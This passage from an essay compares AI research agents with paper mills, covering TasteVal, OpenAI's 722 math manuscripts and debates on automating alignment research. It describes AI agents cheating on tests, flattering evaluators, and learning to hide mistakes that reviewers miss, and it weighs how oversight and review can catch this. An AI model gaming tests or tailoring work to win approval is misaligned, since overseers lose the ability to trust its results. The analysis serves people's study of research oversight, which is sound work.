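The models were also less careful about random variation. The strongest human experts first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Repeating experiments is the kind of effort that selection removed from Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories, and a reviewer who reads only the finished paper may not notice that it is missing.

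TasteVal gave the models their problems, so it did not test whether they could choose a question worth answering. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI-designed studies with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research using only papers available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the published work in broad direction but fell well short in their concrete methods. Proposals scored well for predicting what other people would do, so one better than anything published could still score badly. Even so, both papers suggest that agents may soon produce many competent studies that nobody particularly needs.

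Agents can also leave much better records than mills do. After each TasteVal run, an AI auditor examined the complete transcripts and logs for cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed each flag by hand and discarded the results that broke the rules. Editors have no comparable records to examine when they suspect a mill. But an agent's records help outsiders only if the developer shares them, and most published agents still come without logs.

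Perhaps the most important difference is that a company using an agent to improve its own models, unlike a mill's customer, needs the results to be right and finds out fairly quickly if they aren't. This safeguard applies only to research that the company itself will use. A company that sells agents to doctors who need papers for promotion would have the same customers as a paper mill, and a company that advertises its agent's acceptance rate has a reason to optimize for acceptance.

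### Mathematics, where a computer can check the result

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. In health survey research, such a ratio would be alarming because many of the successes could be flukes. But a proof is no less valid because the model failed on thousands of other problems, so publishing only the successes does not mislead anyone about whether they are correct.

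The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. The checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so polishing the prose doesn't help a proof pass. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but that usually takes much less work than checking a long proof. The other 55%, roughly 400 manuscripts, still need human readers to check them or someone to translate them into code.

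OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

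Retracted clinical trials, by comparison, had stayed in the literature for a median of 21 months. Errors are easier to prove in mathematics, and OpenAI had no commercial interest in defending a broken argument. But the release attracted far more attention than a typical batch of papers, and three withdrawals in one day do not show how many errors remain in manuscripts that nobody has read closely.

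Even a correct proof can be unwelcome. The Chinese report quotes a group of professional mathematicians who said that nobody had asked for this work and called the release a show of power. Earlier, in August, OpenAI had published ten results, each with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that mathematicians accused the company of breaking academic norms that month. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results. That answers a different complaint, because a proof checker does not check whether a paper properly credits earlier researchers.

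*A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) warns that mills could start selling correct mathematics. A company would train one program to recognize important open questions and another to try to solve them. If the second program solved even a small share, a third could filter the answers by turning them into computer-checked proofs. The company would then sell the authorship. Some experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought this plausible within a few years and could not suggest how a journal would detect it. Detecting AI-written text would not help, because the buyer could rewrite the paper.

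The buyers' false credit would still affect who gets jobs and grants. Mathematics itself would suffer much less than cancer research does from fake papers, because readers could rely on the theorems. The damage would depend on how well the company chose its questions, since a correct theorem may add almost nothing if nobody needs it, and a proof checker does not measure importance. If correct proofs become very easy to produce, editors will have to select mainly for importance, and producers will learn what looks important to an editor. Proof checking therefore limits what producers can fake, but they still have an incentive to optimize for acceptance.

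### Where the comparison fits best

The paper mill precedent applies least to mathematics with computer-checked proofs. It applies somewhat more to machine learning experiments, because a reviewer can rerun the code but may not see the runs that the agent left out. It applies most where a reviewer's judgment is the only check and nobody will use the result soon enough to discover that it is wrong.

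Some alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, fits that description. AI companies increasingly expect to use agents for this work, because they doubt that human researchers can keep up with systems that improve themselves. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes their fear as humanity being "left in the dust".

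Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, gives a cautiously optimistic answer in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on a test. Some resembles ordinary science, in which researchers propose explanations and test them with further experiments. The rest is conceptual, and experiments and formal proofs help little with it, so people have to evaluate it by thinking about the argument, as they do in philosophy.

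People have a fairly good record of judging ordinary science, and Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is ordinary science. Agents could do much of this work first, including research on how to evaluate other agents, and the results could help people automate the conceptual part of alignment research. Companies will also pay to solve some of the same problems, because they want agents that do good work in biology or engineering, where an agent can flatter its evaluators or cheat too.

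Paper mills are a reason for caution about the record of ordinary science. People also evaluate cancer biology by experiment, yet mills published there for years because hardly anyone repeated the experiments. Being able to test a result helps only if someone does it, and an agent can produce claims much faster than people can test them. Other agents might run the tests, but people would then need a way to evaluate those agents too.

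Carlsmith's example of an alibi helps explain why fluent research becomes weaker evidence. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent story partly because most people could not invent one. If the suspect could easily invent it, the detective would have much less reason to believe it. Reviewers long trusted a plausible set of blots partly because it, too, was hard to invent. As convincing papers become easier to produce, reviewers need to know more about how the agent worked, and reading the paper more carefully is only a partial substitute.

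Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic. They consider agents that are not trying to sabotage anything. If developers train these agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers miss. Tortured phrases disappeared in much the same way, except that with agents no one has to decide to hide anything. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would not make and that reviewers may not think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

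Their other main worry is about combining results. Before releasing a model, a company has to judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that the model is safe. Suppose, as an illustration, that ten papers support this conclusion and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20%. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions. OpenAI's sign error was a small example of how one mistake can undermine several papers, in that case three, but the dependence there was easy to see.

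In most fields, researchers eventually discover mistakes when someone builds on the work and it fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot safely rely on this, because the failure might be the release of a dangerous system. Carlsmith agrees that a mistake here could do far more harm than a failed experiment elsewhere. The argument is strongest for systems much more capable than present ones. Researchers can still test many methods on weaker models, where failures do limited harm, but they have to judge whether the results will hold for stronger ones.

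In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter says that a person can usually check an agent's claim that a paper overlooks something, but nobody can directly confirm a claim that it overlooks nothing. A reviewer has the same difficulty with an NHANES paper whose author ran 95 other tests and never mentioned them. Carlsmith replies that this problem also affects other sciences and does not by itself make alignment research harder, although he accepts that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate.

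Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark is meant to measure how well models judge alignment research. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare pairs of proposals and kept 92 comparisons. Models agreed with the preferred answer about 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. A model trained to match these preferences might become a better judge, but it would learn what researchers approve of, which is the kind of reward that paper mills exploited. On LessWrong, a reader objected that the benchmark gives Anthropic a general test of research judgment to train on. A defender of the work replied that it is unclear whether gains on one such test would carry over to others.

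The difference between a developer, which wants results that work, and a mill's customer is less clear for safety assessments. A company wants to know whether its model is dangerous, but it may also need a favorable assessment before it can release the model. It then needs the truth and also benefits from acceptance, as a mill's customer does. Even if companies don't seek false reassurance, they should not reward an agent for concluding that a model is safe, and someone without a stake in the release should check the work.

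Bowkis and colleagues propose two lines of research that address weaknesses also seen with paper mills. In the first, an agent would condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies, so that people would have less to check and fewer hidden connections to find. In the second, one team would plant errors in a collection of papers and another team, helped by agents, would look for them. Because the organizers would know how many errors were planted, they could measure how many the reviewers missed before relying on those reviewers to judge a real safety assessment. Investigators of paper mills have no such total, since they can count only the mill papers they find.
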